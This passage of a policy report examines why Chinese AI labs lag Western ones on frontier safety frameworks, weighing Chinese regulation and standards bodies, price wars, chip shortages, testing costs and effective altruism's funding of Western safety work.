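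The documents most relevant to catastrophic risk have the least legal force. The ethics measures might eventually become an exception, since they require companies as well as universities to set up review committees, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) predicts that their effect will depend on supporting standards that state institutes have yet to write. The agent guidelines, as described by Reuters, come closest to addressing loss of control. They list "operational loss of control" as a risk and call for users to keep the final decision over what an agent does.

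Voluntary guidance can become binding quickly in China. TC260 drafted a plan for turning Framework 1.0 into standards four months after publishing the framework. Sheehan and Singer compare the frameworks to the voluntary risk guidance of America's standards agency, NIST, and expect China to convert its version into binding requirements much faster. Their example of standards already in effect, though, is the labelling of AI-generated content, which is the part of the framework closest to the regulator's long-standing concerns and the first to become enforceable.

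### The new working group and the planned law

A working group that TC260 set up on 20 March 2026 will largely determine whether the catastrophic parts follow. The group, known as WG9, deals only with AI. Previously, a group that also covered subjects such as quantum computing handled most of the committee's AI safety standards. According to AI Safety in China, WG9's chair is Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, and one of its four vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise one another's test results. Concordia AI has since joined the group.

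Its first work plan was more conventional. In April TC260 listed six priorities for 2026: security grades for AI applications, ways to judge how mature an organisation's AI security is, human-like chatbots, agents, guardrails, and data protection. The list omits weapons misuse and loss of control, although work on agents could touch on loss of control. A 90-page TC260 report on agents proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. It dealt mostly with leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, but also proposed limits on how much an agent may do by itself.

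A general AI law would be the other route. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation, Reuters reported. That commits China only to studying a law, but legal scholars have already drafted proposals. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants developers to monitor and assess the risk of catastrophic crises caused by loss of control or by one failure setting off others. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law have called for rules on accountability for extreme risks. A third draft, from Nanjing University, is a 13-page "basic law" that would ban some uses, including terrorism and harm to national security, and leave the detail to later regulations.

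Two articles in state media in April argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a single national law because a fixed statute could not keep up with the technology. The newsletter AI Safety in China was still covering expert drafts in October. China has usually added AI clauses to existing laws, as it did with the Cybersecurity Law, where the newsletter found no new binding duties for developers. If legislators adopt the scholars' wording, Chinese labs could for the first time have a statutory duty to look for catastrophic risks, but nothing official yet commits legislators to adopting it.

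### How well the state explains the gap

The rules strongly support the explanation in one respect, because a Chinese company can file its model, pass every test in the standard and label its output correctly without running a dangerous-capability evaluation. Graylin and colleagues found that chemical, biological and nuclear misuse received comparatively little attention in Shanghai. The *AI Safety Index* grades also fit this, since Z.ai and Alibaba did better on current harms, which are close to what the regulator tests, than on risk assessment, which it mostly does not cover.

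Some people argue that compliance crowds out frontier safety. A company has to sample every data source twice, filter all of its data, train and examine its labellers, and keep thousands of questions and keywords up to date. The developers Graylin and colleagues met found the existing rules burdensome. After doing all this, a small lab may have no staff left to study how its model behaves under threat of shutdown.

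The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Without figures on how many people do this work, the size of the effect is a guess. Few of the people who sample web pages for obscenity could otherwise be testing a model's knowledge of virology. Some of the effort also carries over, because a company with a question bank, trained reviewers and a habit of retesting could add weapons questions at modest cost. A shortage of staff should also hurt the start-ups most, yet they did better than the big internet companies in SemiAnalysis's count. The rules' omissions probably matter more than the labour needed to comply with them.

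If Chinese companies simply adopted the state's idea of safety, theirs should have widened when the state's did, but the dates fit this explanation poorly. TC260 described AI competing with humans for control in September 2024. Twenty-one months later, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek still had no safety framework of their own. They can hardly have missed the warnings, since the acknowledgements in version 2.0 name Alibaba. Some Chinese companies had also promised more at the 2024 Seoul summit. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that none of them had kept their commitments, though it called compliance patchy worldwide.

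A narrower version of the explanation is still consistent with this evidence. It holds that companies respond to what the regulator checks and largely ignore guidance that it publishes but doesn't check. The filing standard barely covers catastrophic risk, so the companies had no more reason to act in 2026 than in 2024. This version is also easier to disprove, because it implies that frontier-risk documents should spread when officials start asking for them at filing, and that a company publishing one earlier needs some other motive. DeepSeek issued its risk policy in December 2026, three months after Framework 3.0. The timing suggests a link, but 3.0 is guidance like its predecessors, so a company acting on it would be going beyond what the regulator checks.

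Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all before any American or European law required one. The lack of a legal duty therefore can't be enough to explain Chinese companies' silence. A strong regulator may discourage companies from volunteering frameworks of their own. Chinese companies had rules for their chatbots from 2023 and could leave safety to the CAC, while American companies had no such authority to defer to and some of them wrote their own rules. But xAI had no such regulator either, and its framework came later and impressed the *AI Safety Index* reviewers much less, so the lack of a regulator doesn't fully explain the Western frameworks.

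## The price war and the chip shortage

China's rules don't stop a lab from testing its models for catastrophic abilities at its own expense. Some people in the industry say the labs can't afford to, because they sell access to their models so cheaply and have so few chips. Two of the start-ups, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and now publish accounts, so outsiders can check part of this claim.

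### How prices fell

Developers mostly sell access through an API, a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to the model. They charge by the token, a chunk of text a little shorter than an English word. In May 2024 DeepSeek, then little known, launched its V2 model at 1 yuan (about 14 American cents) per million tokens of input and 2 yuan per million of output. Its competitors answered within three weeks:

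- Zhipu cut GLM-3 Turbo from 5 yuan per million tokens to 1.
- ByteDance priced the main version of its Doubao model at 0.8 yuan per million input tokens and advertised this as 99.3% below the industry norm.
- Alibaba cut the input price of Qwen-Long from 20 yuan per million to 0.5.
- Baidu made two of its smaller models free, and Tencent made one free.

DeepSeek could charge so little partly because V2 was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. The big internet companies could cut prices too because they had other businesses to support them, which Zhipu did not. Zhipu's cloud business, which sells access to its models, had a gross margin of 3.3% in 2024, meaning that 3.3% of revenue was left after the direct costs of serving customers. That figure comes from the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, which Zhipu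 published under its name at the time, Knowledge Atlas Technology. In the first half of 2025 the margin on API sales was -0.4%, according to 虎嗅网's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business news site.

Prices then rose for a while. In February 2026 Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscription by 30%, and by March it was charging 83% more for API calls than at the end of 2025. Demand still exceeded what its chips could serve. The company told investors that the market was leaving a "blind price war" behind.

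By August, price cuts had resumed, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot all lowering prices, according to The Standard's *Chinas Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half loss narrows* (2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash, which it says outperforms GLM-5.2, at a tenth of the older model's price. MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, said he wanted to reduce the running cost of the next model, M3.1, to about a third of what M3 cost at launch and then cut prices, according to 第一财经's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026). This round may do less damage than the first because costs are falling too. Z.ai says its own cost per token has fallen 80% since the start of the year.

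### Open weights as a business

Most Chinese labs also publish their weights, which holds prices down. Once a model is public under a permissive licence, any cloud company can run it and sell access. The cloud company pays for chips and electricity but not for training, so it can charge little more than the running cost. If the developer charges much more than that, its customers can switch to a cheaper cloud company.

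A developer that gives its model away therefore has to earn money somewhere else. Alibaba uses the free Qwen models to bring customers to its cloud, as Meinhardt and colleagues describe. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no cloud and have worked with outside providers, and DeepSeek has reportedly installed its models on site at Chinese public bodies. Moonshot asks for less in its licence for Kimi K2, which requires a company to credit Kimi if its service has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month.

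One company cannot easily leave this arrangement by itself. Baidu's chief executive was among China's strongest advocates of proprietary models until June 2025, when the company released the weights of Ernie 4.5. Alibaba limited some sizes of its 2024 models to research use, then released the 2025 generation under a licence that allows almost any use. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that American companies earn far more direct revenue from their closed models, while Chinese companies attract more developers (Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*).

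The developer of an open model pays for its safety testing, but every company that hosts the model benefits. A company that sells a closed model can at least add the cost to its price.

### What the accounts show

The half-year figures below come from Z.ai's and MiniMax's reports, both titled *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

| Company and period | Revenue | Gross margin | Research and development | Loss | Research spending per unit of revenue |
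|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, 2024 | RMB 312m | 56.3% | RMB 2,195m | RMB 2,958m | 7.0 |
| Z.ai, 2025 | RMB 724m | 41.0% | RMB 3,180m | RMB 4,718m | 4.4 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2026 | RMB 954m | 26.4% | RMB 2,131m | RMB 2,072m | 2.2 |
| MiniMax, first half of 2025 | $30m | 12.1% | $124m | $402m | 4.1 |
| MiniMax, first half of 2026 | $117m | 17.9% | $297m | $358m | 2.5 |

MiniMax's loss in early 2025 looks worse than it was because it includes $254 million for a change in the book value of investors' shares, which cost the company no cash. Without such items, its loss roughly doubled in a year, from $139 million to $293 million.

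Z.ai's overall margin fell by more than half in eighteen months, mainly because the company used to earn most of its money by installing models on customers' own computers, a more profitable business, and now gets 86.5% of its revenue from the API. The price war was not the main cause, since the margin on API sales rose from 3.3% to 24.6% over the same period. It hurt Z.ai earlier, in the years when selling access brought in almost nothing.

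Both companies spend more than twice their revenue on research, so investors pay for most of it, including any safety work. Low prices affect the safety budget only indirectly, by making investors less patient, and investors have been patient so far. MiniMax had $1.32 billion in cash at the end of June, enough to cover a little over two years of losses at the current rate.

The companies are still small next to the American leaders. Z.ai's API platform was earning at a rate of $1.6 billion a year by the end of August, and MiniMax had passed $800 million. Anthropic had passed $65 billion a month earlier. (These figures multiply recent revenue up to a full year.)

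### How scarce the chips are

American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and Chinese chips cannot yet replace them. Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 6 million or so, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of work by the research group Epoch AI. Huawei's flagship chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Multiplying the gaps in chip count and performance puts Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

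The computing power available to Chinese labs is harder to estimate, because they also use stockpiled and smuggled chips and rent capacity abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projected that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Chan told the committee that domestic chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, a market in which Nvidia alone had held at least 90% before 2023.

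Chinese labs are short of capital as well. Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend about $650 billion between them in 2026 alone.

The labs are adapting by using domestic chips. Z.ai serves its models from more than 100,000 of them, and MiniMax used Huawei and Alibaba chips to help train M4, which it released in December. But Z.ai has described computing power as short since February 2026, and a lab short of computing power has to divert chips from other work to run a safety test.

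Dangerous-capability evaluations run the model many times on long tasks, so they use the same chips as serving customers. Other safety work uses training chips. Testers may retrain a copy of the model to stop it refusing, so that they can see everything it can do, and developers train the released version further so that it refuses dangerous requests. Filters that check each request for signs of weapons work are an ongoing cost. If they raised serving costs by 5% (an invented figure), Z.ai's API margin in early 2026 would have fallen from 24.6% to about 21%. A year earlier, the same increase would have pushed a business that was just breaking even into a clear loss.

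Much of the remaining safety work needs almost no chips. A company can write a safety framework, choose its danger thresholds, name someone with the power to stop a release and protect whistleblowers without training or running a model. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek still had no framework in June 2026, and a shortage of chips doesn't explain that.

### What testing would cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten estimated what safety testing would cost an American lab. He put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a large lab to do the same work because it pays higher salaries. He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the testing would equal about 0.03% to 0.1% of the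 training cost. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost much more than the tests, and suggested 1% of the training cost.

Chinese labs have much smaller budgets than Western labs, but being smaller does not make it cheaper to test whether a model can hack a power station. Z.ai spent RMB 2,131 million, or about $317 million, on research and development in the first half of 2026. If spending stays the same in the second half, the year's total will be $634 million for Z.ai and $594 million for MiniMax.

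| Assumed yearly cost of testing | Where the figure comes from | Share of Z.ai's research spending | Share of MiniMax's research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | Alexander's estimate of METR's budget | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| $25m | His allowance for a large lab | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| $250m | Ten times that, to include delay and complexity | 39% | 42% |

The research spending for the first half of the year is the only reported figure. The testing costs are Alexander's estimates or multiples of them. The comparison slightly favors the Chinese labs, because Alexander compared testing costs with the cost of one training run, while the table compares them with the whole research budget.

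Even so, the $25 million programme would take up about forty times as large a share of Z.ai's budget as of the American budget Alexander imagines. That is a real burden, and would have been about 8% of Z.ai's research spending in 2024. But the last row overstates the cost of a delay for Z.ai, because a delay costs a company the revenue the new model would have brought in, and Z.ai has much less revenue to lose than OpenAI.

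A lower estimate uses Chinese costs. MiniMax paid its 568 employees $68.9 million in six months, including shares, or about $243,000 each a year. At that rate, ten people working only on dangerous capabilities would cost about $2.4 million a year. 郑 (2026), in *AI周报*, reported DeepSeek's calculation that each Huawei card running its V4.1 Flash model corresponds to about 118 yuan of revenue an hour at off-peak prices. A lab that took 1,000 such cards away from paying customers for two weeks to test a new model would give up 1,000 × 336 hours × 118 yuan, or about 40 million yuan ($5.9 million). The ten people and one such test would cost about $8 million, or 1.3% of Z.ai's yearly research spending. The 1,000 cards and two weeks are assumptions, and probably more than a basic evaluation needs.

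Frequent releases would raise the cost of testing more than thoroughness would. Z.ai released six versions of GLM in about eleven months. Testing all six on that scale would cost $35 million, excluding salaries.

Z.ai already runs some of these tests. It told investors that its model had scored 84.5% on CyberGym and completed 130 tasks on ExploitGym, two benchmarks of skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and compared the results favourably with those of American models. A Western lab would report such scores in a system card as evidence of danger and explain what safeguards it had added, but Z.ai presented them as a reason to buy its cybersecurity product. The company had paid for the chips and staff to measure a dangerous capability, but it left out a threshold at which the score would count as a problem, which would have cost less than the testing.

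### Cannot pay, will not slow down, gains no customers

People who blame money for the gap may mean any of three things, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

The weakest claim is that Chinese labs cannot afford safety work. A basic programme would cost Z.ai or MiniMax somewhere between 1% and 6% of its research budget, which would be unwelcome but possible. The claim does fit the thin staffing. MiniMax trains language and video models, runs consumer apps and serves more than 230 countries and regions with 568 people, so moving ten of them to safety would be noticeable. But the internet giants did worse than the start-ups in SemiAnalysis's count, and $25 million a year would be only about 0.14% of Alibaba's planned AI investment. DeepSeek and Moonshot had far less computing power than Alibaba, yet when Meinhardt and colleagues compared four Chinese model families from 2025, they noted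 safety sections in the technical reports for DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, but not in those for Alibaba's Qwen3 or Z.ai's GLM-4.5.

A better-supported claim is that the labs could pay for safety testing but will not slow down for it. Z.ai tells investors that companies compete to bring more capable models to market "at a faster pace and with better cost-efficiency". It went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 with one month of extra training on the same architecture, so two weeks of testing before launch would have made that step about half as long again. The people Alexander consulted also thought delay and complexity were most of the burden of testing. A hurry to release would also explain why most of the safety results that SemiAnalysis found came out after the model did, whereas a company with no money for tests would have had no results to publish.

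The third claim is that safety work wins no customers. Z.ai in effect tested this in August when, before announcing GLM-5.3-Flash, it released the model anonymously as Ox-Alpha on two developer platforms, OpenCode and OpenRouter. Within a week Ox-Alpha was the most-used model on both, and it processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. Users could not have chosen it for its maker's safety record, because nobody outside the company knew who had made it. Developers trying out a new coding model are probably the least cautious customers in the market, and a bank or a ministry would ask more questions. But Z.ai says such buyers ask for data security, compliance and control over their own systems, and a company can provide all of those without checking whether its model knows how to make a pathogen.

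Investors don't seem to be asking either. Z.ai's annual results summarise twelve principal risks, including competition, regulation, the loss of key researchers and dependence on outside suppliers of computing power. The summary doesn't include the risk that somebody might use the company's models to cause a disaster, though it refers readers to the prospectus for a fuller list.

Companies' reluctance to slow down and customers' indifference to safety affect rich companies as much as poor ones, so the giants' record doesn't count against either explanation. But both also apply in the West, where OpenAI and Google DeepMind race each other and their customers care mostly about price and performance. Anthropic was a start-up less than three years old when it published its first safety framework. Competition can explain why a lab with no other reason to publish a framework doesn't publish one,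 but not why three Western labs had another reason.

### The money arriving in 2026

Some Chinese labs now have much more to spend, which should help distinguish between these claims. According to reports collected by Peng (2026) in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion, and perhaps as much as $15 billion, in October 2026, with Tencent among the backers. The lower figure is 480 times the $25 million cost of Alexander's programme.

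If DeepSeek has been unable to pay for safety work, it will probably now hire testers and publish the results of dangerous-capability tests by the day it releases its next major model. If it has been unwilling to slow down, it will spend the money on more chips and faster releases, and any results will keep arriving late. Peng noted that DeepSeek was hiring heavily that October for a team that manages computing capacity.

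DeepSeek published a risk policy on 3 December, but a policy costs very little to write, so it is little evidence either way of whether financial pressure affects the company's safety work. A delayed release would be better evidence. The policy requires an internal committee to approve the release of weights for models above a certain risk level, and DeepSeek would have to give something up to hold a model back.

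Earlier funding had little visible effect. Z.ai raised about HK$5 billion ($640 million) from its listing in January, and five months later it still had no safety framework.

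## How far Western frontier safety rests on effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) might explain the gap if money doesn't, because the movement's donors financed some of the Western labs and its members founded or joined them. China had few of either. The history of Anthropic and OpenAI supports this explanation well. Google DeepMind fits it less easily, and some Western companies that hire from the same talent pool have much worse safety records.

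### The grants

Effective altruism's largest AI funder grew out of GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007 to compare charities. GiveWell formed a partnership with the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The partnership became Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events in the field since 2005, the funder's spending on technical safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $6.6 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017.

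Most of the 2017 money was a single grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected to gain more from the partnership than from what the money would buy. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for research on alignment, getting AI systems to do what their makers intend.

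The people involved were closely connected. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Christiano founded the research centre where the idea of a safety framework was developed.

Other grants built up the research groups around the labs. The sums below come from *A genealogy of AI safety* and from grant pages such as Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) and *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017). Figures for 2026 come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

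| Date | Recipient | Sum | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.6m over two years | Stuart Russell's academic safety centre |
| March 2017 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | $2.0m | Philosophy of global risks; closed in 2024 |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30m over three years | General support, with a board seat |
| October 2017 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $3.75m over three years | Mathematical theory of ideal agents |
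| 2019 | CSET, Georgetown | $55m over five years | AI and security policy |
| 2021–2023 | Redwood Research | $25.4m | Controlling models that may be untrustworthy |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | $68m over three years | Data on AI progress |
| 2026 | Resolution | $160m | Alignment research |

The same donors paid to bring people into the field. Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, gave individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000 each, according to an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). A graduate who wanted to spend a year learning to test models could get a grant without a university post or a job at a lab.

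No study has established what share of all frontier-safety money comes from effective altruism, but a table of charitable funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) allows an estimate for 2025. It lists $409 million from Coefficient, about 72% of the total, and the other funders with a figure for that year gave about $157 million. Some money may be counted twice, because funders sometimes give through one another. Using Coefficient's own figure of $351 million for technical safety, security and training, its share would be 69%. Most of the rest came from donors with long-standing ties to the same community. Schmidt Sciences, a more conventional science foundation, gave $10 million, or less than 2%.

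### Anthropic's investors and staff

Anthropic started at the beginning of 2021 and needed far more money than a charity would normally give. That May, Anthropic (2021) announced a first round of $124 million, led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on extinction risk. Moskovitz took part, as did the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic, and some investors from outside the movement, such as Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of the movement's biggest donors, led the second round of $580 million before his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. Anthropic had about 40 employees when it raised that round.

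The personal ties are just as close. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a March 2025 post on the movement's main forum, noted that Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign a pledge to give at least a tenth of his income to effective charities. One of the three members of the trust that can control Anthropic then headed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The post complained that the company played these ties down. Daniela Amodei had told Wired that "effective altruism" was "a bit of an outdated term". An Anthropic employee replied that the company was far closer to the movement than almost any other large firm, though much less close than the movement's own organisations.

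Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026, according to *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* in Transformer, a newsletter that Coefficient mainly funds. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. They are a small part of Anthropic's staff of thousands, and the conference was harder to attend for DeepMind's staff in London. But distance can't explain the whole difference, because OpenAI is also in San Francisco.

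### Where the first frameworks came from

In 2022 Beth Barnes started ARC Evals, a team that tested models for dangerous abilities, inside the research centre Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI. The team, now an independent nonprofit called METR, developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy, a safety framework in which the lab promises to halt if its safeguards fall behind its models. Anthropic published the first one and thanked ARC Evals for its help. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own frameworks.

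People within the movement also weakened Anthropic's commitment to pause. Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei and joined Anthropic in January 2025, led the policy rewrite that the company announced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute has asked Anthropic to restore the commitment. Karnofsky defends measures that get companies to do more to reduce risk without slowing them down, which some critics within the movement consider a convenient conclusion for people who own Anthropic shares. Ties to the movement therefore help explain why Western labs have frameworks, but they are a poor predictor of how strict those frameworks are.

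### Sources outside the movement

DeepMind is the main exception to podcast host Labenz's view that the field came out of Western nonprofits. Shane Legg, who co-founded the company in 2010, wrote his 2008 doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in 2011 he ranked AI as his number one risk for the century. The name "effective altruism" dates only from the end of that year.

Legg did have contact with people who later joined the movement. He and Hassabis spoke in 2010 at a conference run by the institute now called MIRI, and Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an academic study, traces effective altruism, existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) and AI safety to separate origins, and describes how the three ideas brought several communities together. DeepMind came out of a worry about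 superintelligence that existed before there was EA funding for it.

Academic machine learning also contributed, though less than one might expect. Universities supplied neural networks and reinforcement learning, but Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside academia. Russell's centre at Berkeley is the best-known exception, and Open Philanthropy backed it from the start. China's professors publish papers on the subject but don't write companies' policies.

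Companies also had commercial reasons to do some of this work. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, showed how to train a system on people's judgments of which of two behaviours was better. The technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, started as safety research but also made chatbots more pleasant and useful. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, when it was ordinary engineering. Chinese labs use versions of it too, since they didn't need to be persuaded about extinction to adopt the part of the movement's research that improved their products.

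Governments later contributed money and laws. The same dataset lists $159 million from Britain's AI Security Institute, $74 million from the British research agency ARIA, and smaller sums from Canada, the United States and Australia, for a total of about $309 million, or 40% of the value of the individual grants it records. Its finding that public money overtook philanthropy around 2023 is probably wrong, because it leaves out donors' annual totals to avoid double counting. Coefficient alone says it committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025, so philanthropy would still be ahead unless the dataset has also missed a lot of government money. The comparison excludes what the labs spend on their own safety teams.

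The new laws matter more than the grants for the present gap, but they came too late to explain the first three frameworks.

### Effective altruism in China

In 2018 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours, advised the movement not to rush to translate its material into Chinese. He had spent almost a year in China and spoke basic Chinese. In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism* he argued that first impressions are very hard to undo, and that in China a bad one could also bring censorship. He also thought that much of the English material was out of date and that mass publicity tended to oversimplify the ideas.

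Translation was also a problem. The Chinese name then in use for the movement (有效利他主义) implied heavy self-sacrifice, sounded foreign and resembled the name of a political ideology. One rendering of "existential risk" differed by one character from the Chinese title of a computer game. Todd suggested finding a small number of people with the right expertise, building up to a community of about 100, and only then writing for the public, perhaps starting from Mozi, a philosopher from around 400 BC who taught equal concern for everyone.

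Some people in the movement think this advice did lasting harm. A commenter on *Question about contacting EAs in China* says the advice delayed most translation for many years. Sasha Cooper, who gave money to a Chinese EA group through Manifund's *EA Community Building Initiative in China*, blames a "single speculative, outdated" post for holding the movement back in China. Todd later wrote that he had become more favourable to expansion, and praised the Tianxia Fellowship, a Chinese programme, as a good example.

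One forum post is unlikely to have made so much difference, because the attempts that people did make ran into other obstacles. In September 2022 a student at New York University's Shanghai campus started an eight-week course based on the movement's introductory programme. According to the organiser's *Retrospective case study of community building landscape*, the advertisements avoided the movement's vocabulary. Nine of the twelve participants in the final term attended every meeting, and one began seriously considering a career in AI safety. The committee that approves student clubs worried about foreign influence because the group had ties to the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, and the activities stopped indefinitely after two terms.

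Foreign money faces stricter limits. A law in force since January 2017 requires foreign nonprofits to register with the police authorities and find an official Chinese sponsor before they open an office on the mainland. It bars them from raising money there, and it bars Chinese groups from accepting money from foreign nonprofits that have neither registered nor filed their activities. Open Philanthropy could hardly have funded an organisation like Redwood Research in Beijing under these rules. Some foreign funders still try to work within them. The Astralis Foundation, a British and Swedish charity, supports AI safety capacity in Asia, including China, and told job applicants in August 2026 that it had mobilised more than $60 million that year for all its work.

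The law doesn't stop Chinese donors from donating. The group that Cooper supported gets most of its money from wealthy people in China. It asked foreign donors for $70,000 and received $3,934. It says in Manifund's *ChineseEA Communities* that it has held more than ten events with about 50 people at each, and that it stays anonymous because a Chinese organisation does better at home without visible links to foreign platforms. A community of that size could produce a few researchers, but it is much smaller than the network that financed Anthropic.

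A few people did bring the movement's ideas to China. Brian Tse, who together with Todd argued in 2018 that the movement needed China specialists, founded Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that assessed DeepSeek's model in 2026. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, posted in April 2023 by a writer in China using the name Lao Mein, describes Concordia as the only significant AI safety group in the country. Lao Mein knew of one team doing technical alignment work, whose founder paid for everything himself because he couldn't work out how to get Western nonprofit funding.

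Lao Mein also thought effective altruism was a poor fit for China because people there see volunteering for charity as naive. Colleagues who heard about AI risk found it interesting and said they would consider working on it if a company paid well. Commenters objected that the post offered almost no evidence. One of them had given a Chinese magazine an interview on AI safety that drew more than 100,000 views and only friendly comments. Both accounts are individual impressions, but they agree that Chinese people who heard the argument were willing to listen. If they are right, China lacked employers and money for this work more than it lacked believers, and effective altruism would have been only one way to provide the jobs and funding.

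### Comparing the companies

The *AI Safety Index* seems at first to support the explanation. Anthropic, which has the strongest ties to effective altruism, ranked highest, while Meta, xAI and Mistral scored about the same as the three Chinese companies.

Part of this match comes from how the index works. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Russell, one of the seven reviewers, runs the Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy helped to start. One of the six domains is existential safety, a subject this community did more than anyone to establish. Companies earn credit in that domain for supporting outside safety researchers, many of whom the same donors fund. These ties don't make the grades wrong, and Anthropic's was only a C+, but a company with many people from the movement can more easily anticipate what the reviewers will look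 for.

xAI is the hardest case for the explanation. Elon Musk, its founder, gave $10 million for the Future of Life Institute's first research grants in 2015 and helped to found OpenAI because he feared what AI might do. xAI took on Dan Hendrycks as a safety adviser. He runs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that Open Philanthropy has funded. The Future of Life Institute still found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Being near the movement, and even sharing its fears, evidently doesn't make a company do the work. Meta hires in the same cities, but for years its chief AI scientist was Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics of AI catastrophe, so its slow start is less surprising.

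Effective altruism lost its formal power at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days, and two directors with ties to the movement left. Members of the movement still disagree about whether the board acted over safety or whether Altman's conduct toward it was enough to explain the dismissal. OpenAI published its first framework the following month. In May 2024 it disbanded its long-term alignment team, less than a year after promising the team a fifth of the company's computing power. By 2026, however, OpenAI ranked first in the index for risk assessment because of its broad range of tests and outside testers. Some safety practices had evidently continued after the directors left, although by then legal deadlines were also pushing the company to maintain them.

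The effective altruism community explains why some labs lead on safety better than it explains why others lag. Few companies in any industry volunteer long documents on how their product might cause mass deaths, so the silence of Mistral or Alibaba needs no special explanation. Anthropic is the exception, and effective altruism explains it very well, since the movement supplied its early money and much of its outlook. It explains OpenAI in part and Google DeepMind only loosely. The lack of such a community in China explains well why no investor put $124 million into a Beijing start-up of safety researchers. It explains less well why Alibaba or Tencent, with plenty of money and Western examples to copy, took years to write a safety framework.

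Defenders of the explanation can reply that the movement's influence spread well beyond the companies it funded. A speaker at CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, argued that members of this community work across industry, universities and policy organisations, and so continue to influence the debate about AI. The careers of some leading researchers bear this out. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on human feedback, worked on safety at DeepMind, then OpenAI, then Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, previously worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute. On this view, the movement is partly responsible for DeepMind's good score, because DeepMind's safety staff came from the same small labour market and its framework followed a pattern that ARC Evals had drawn up.

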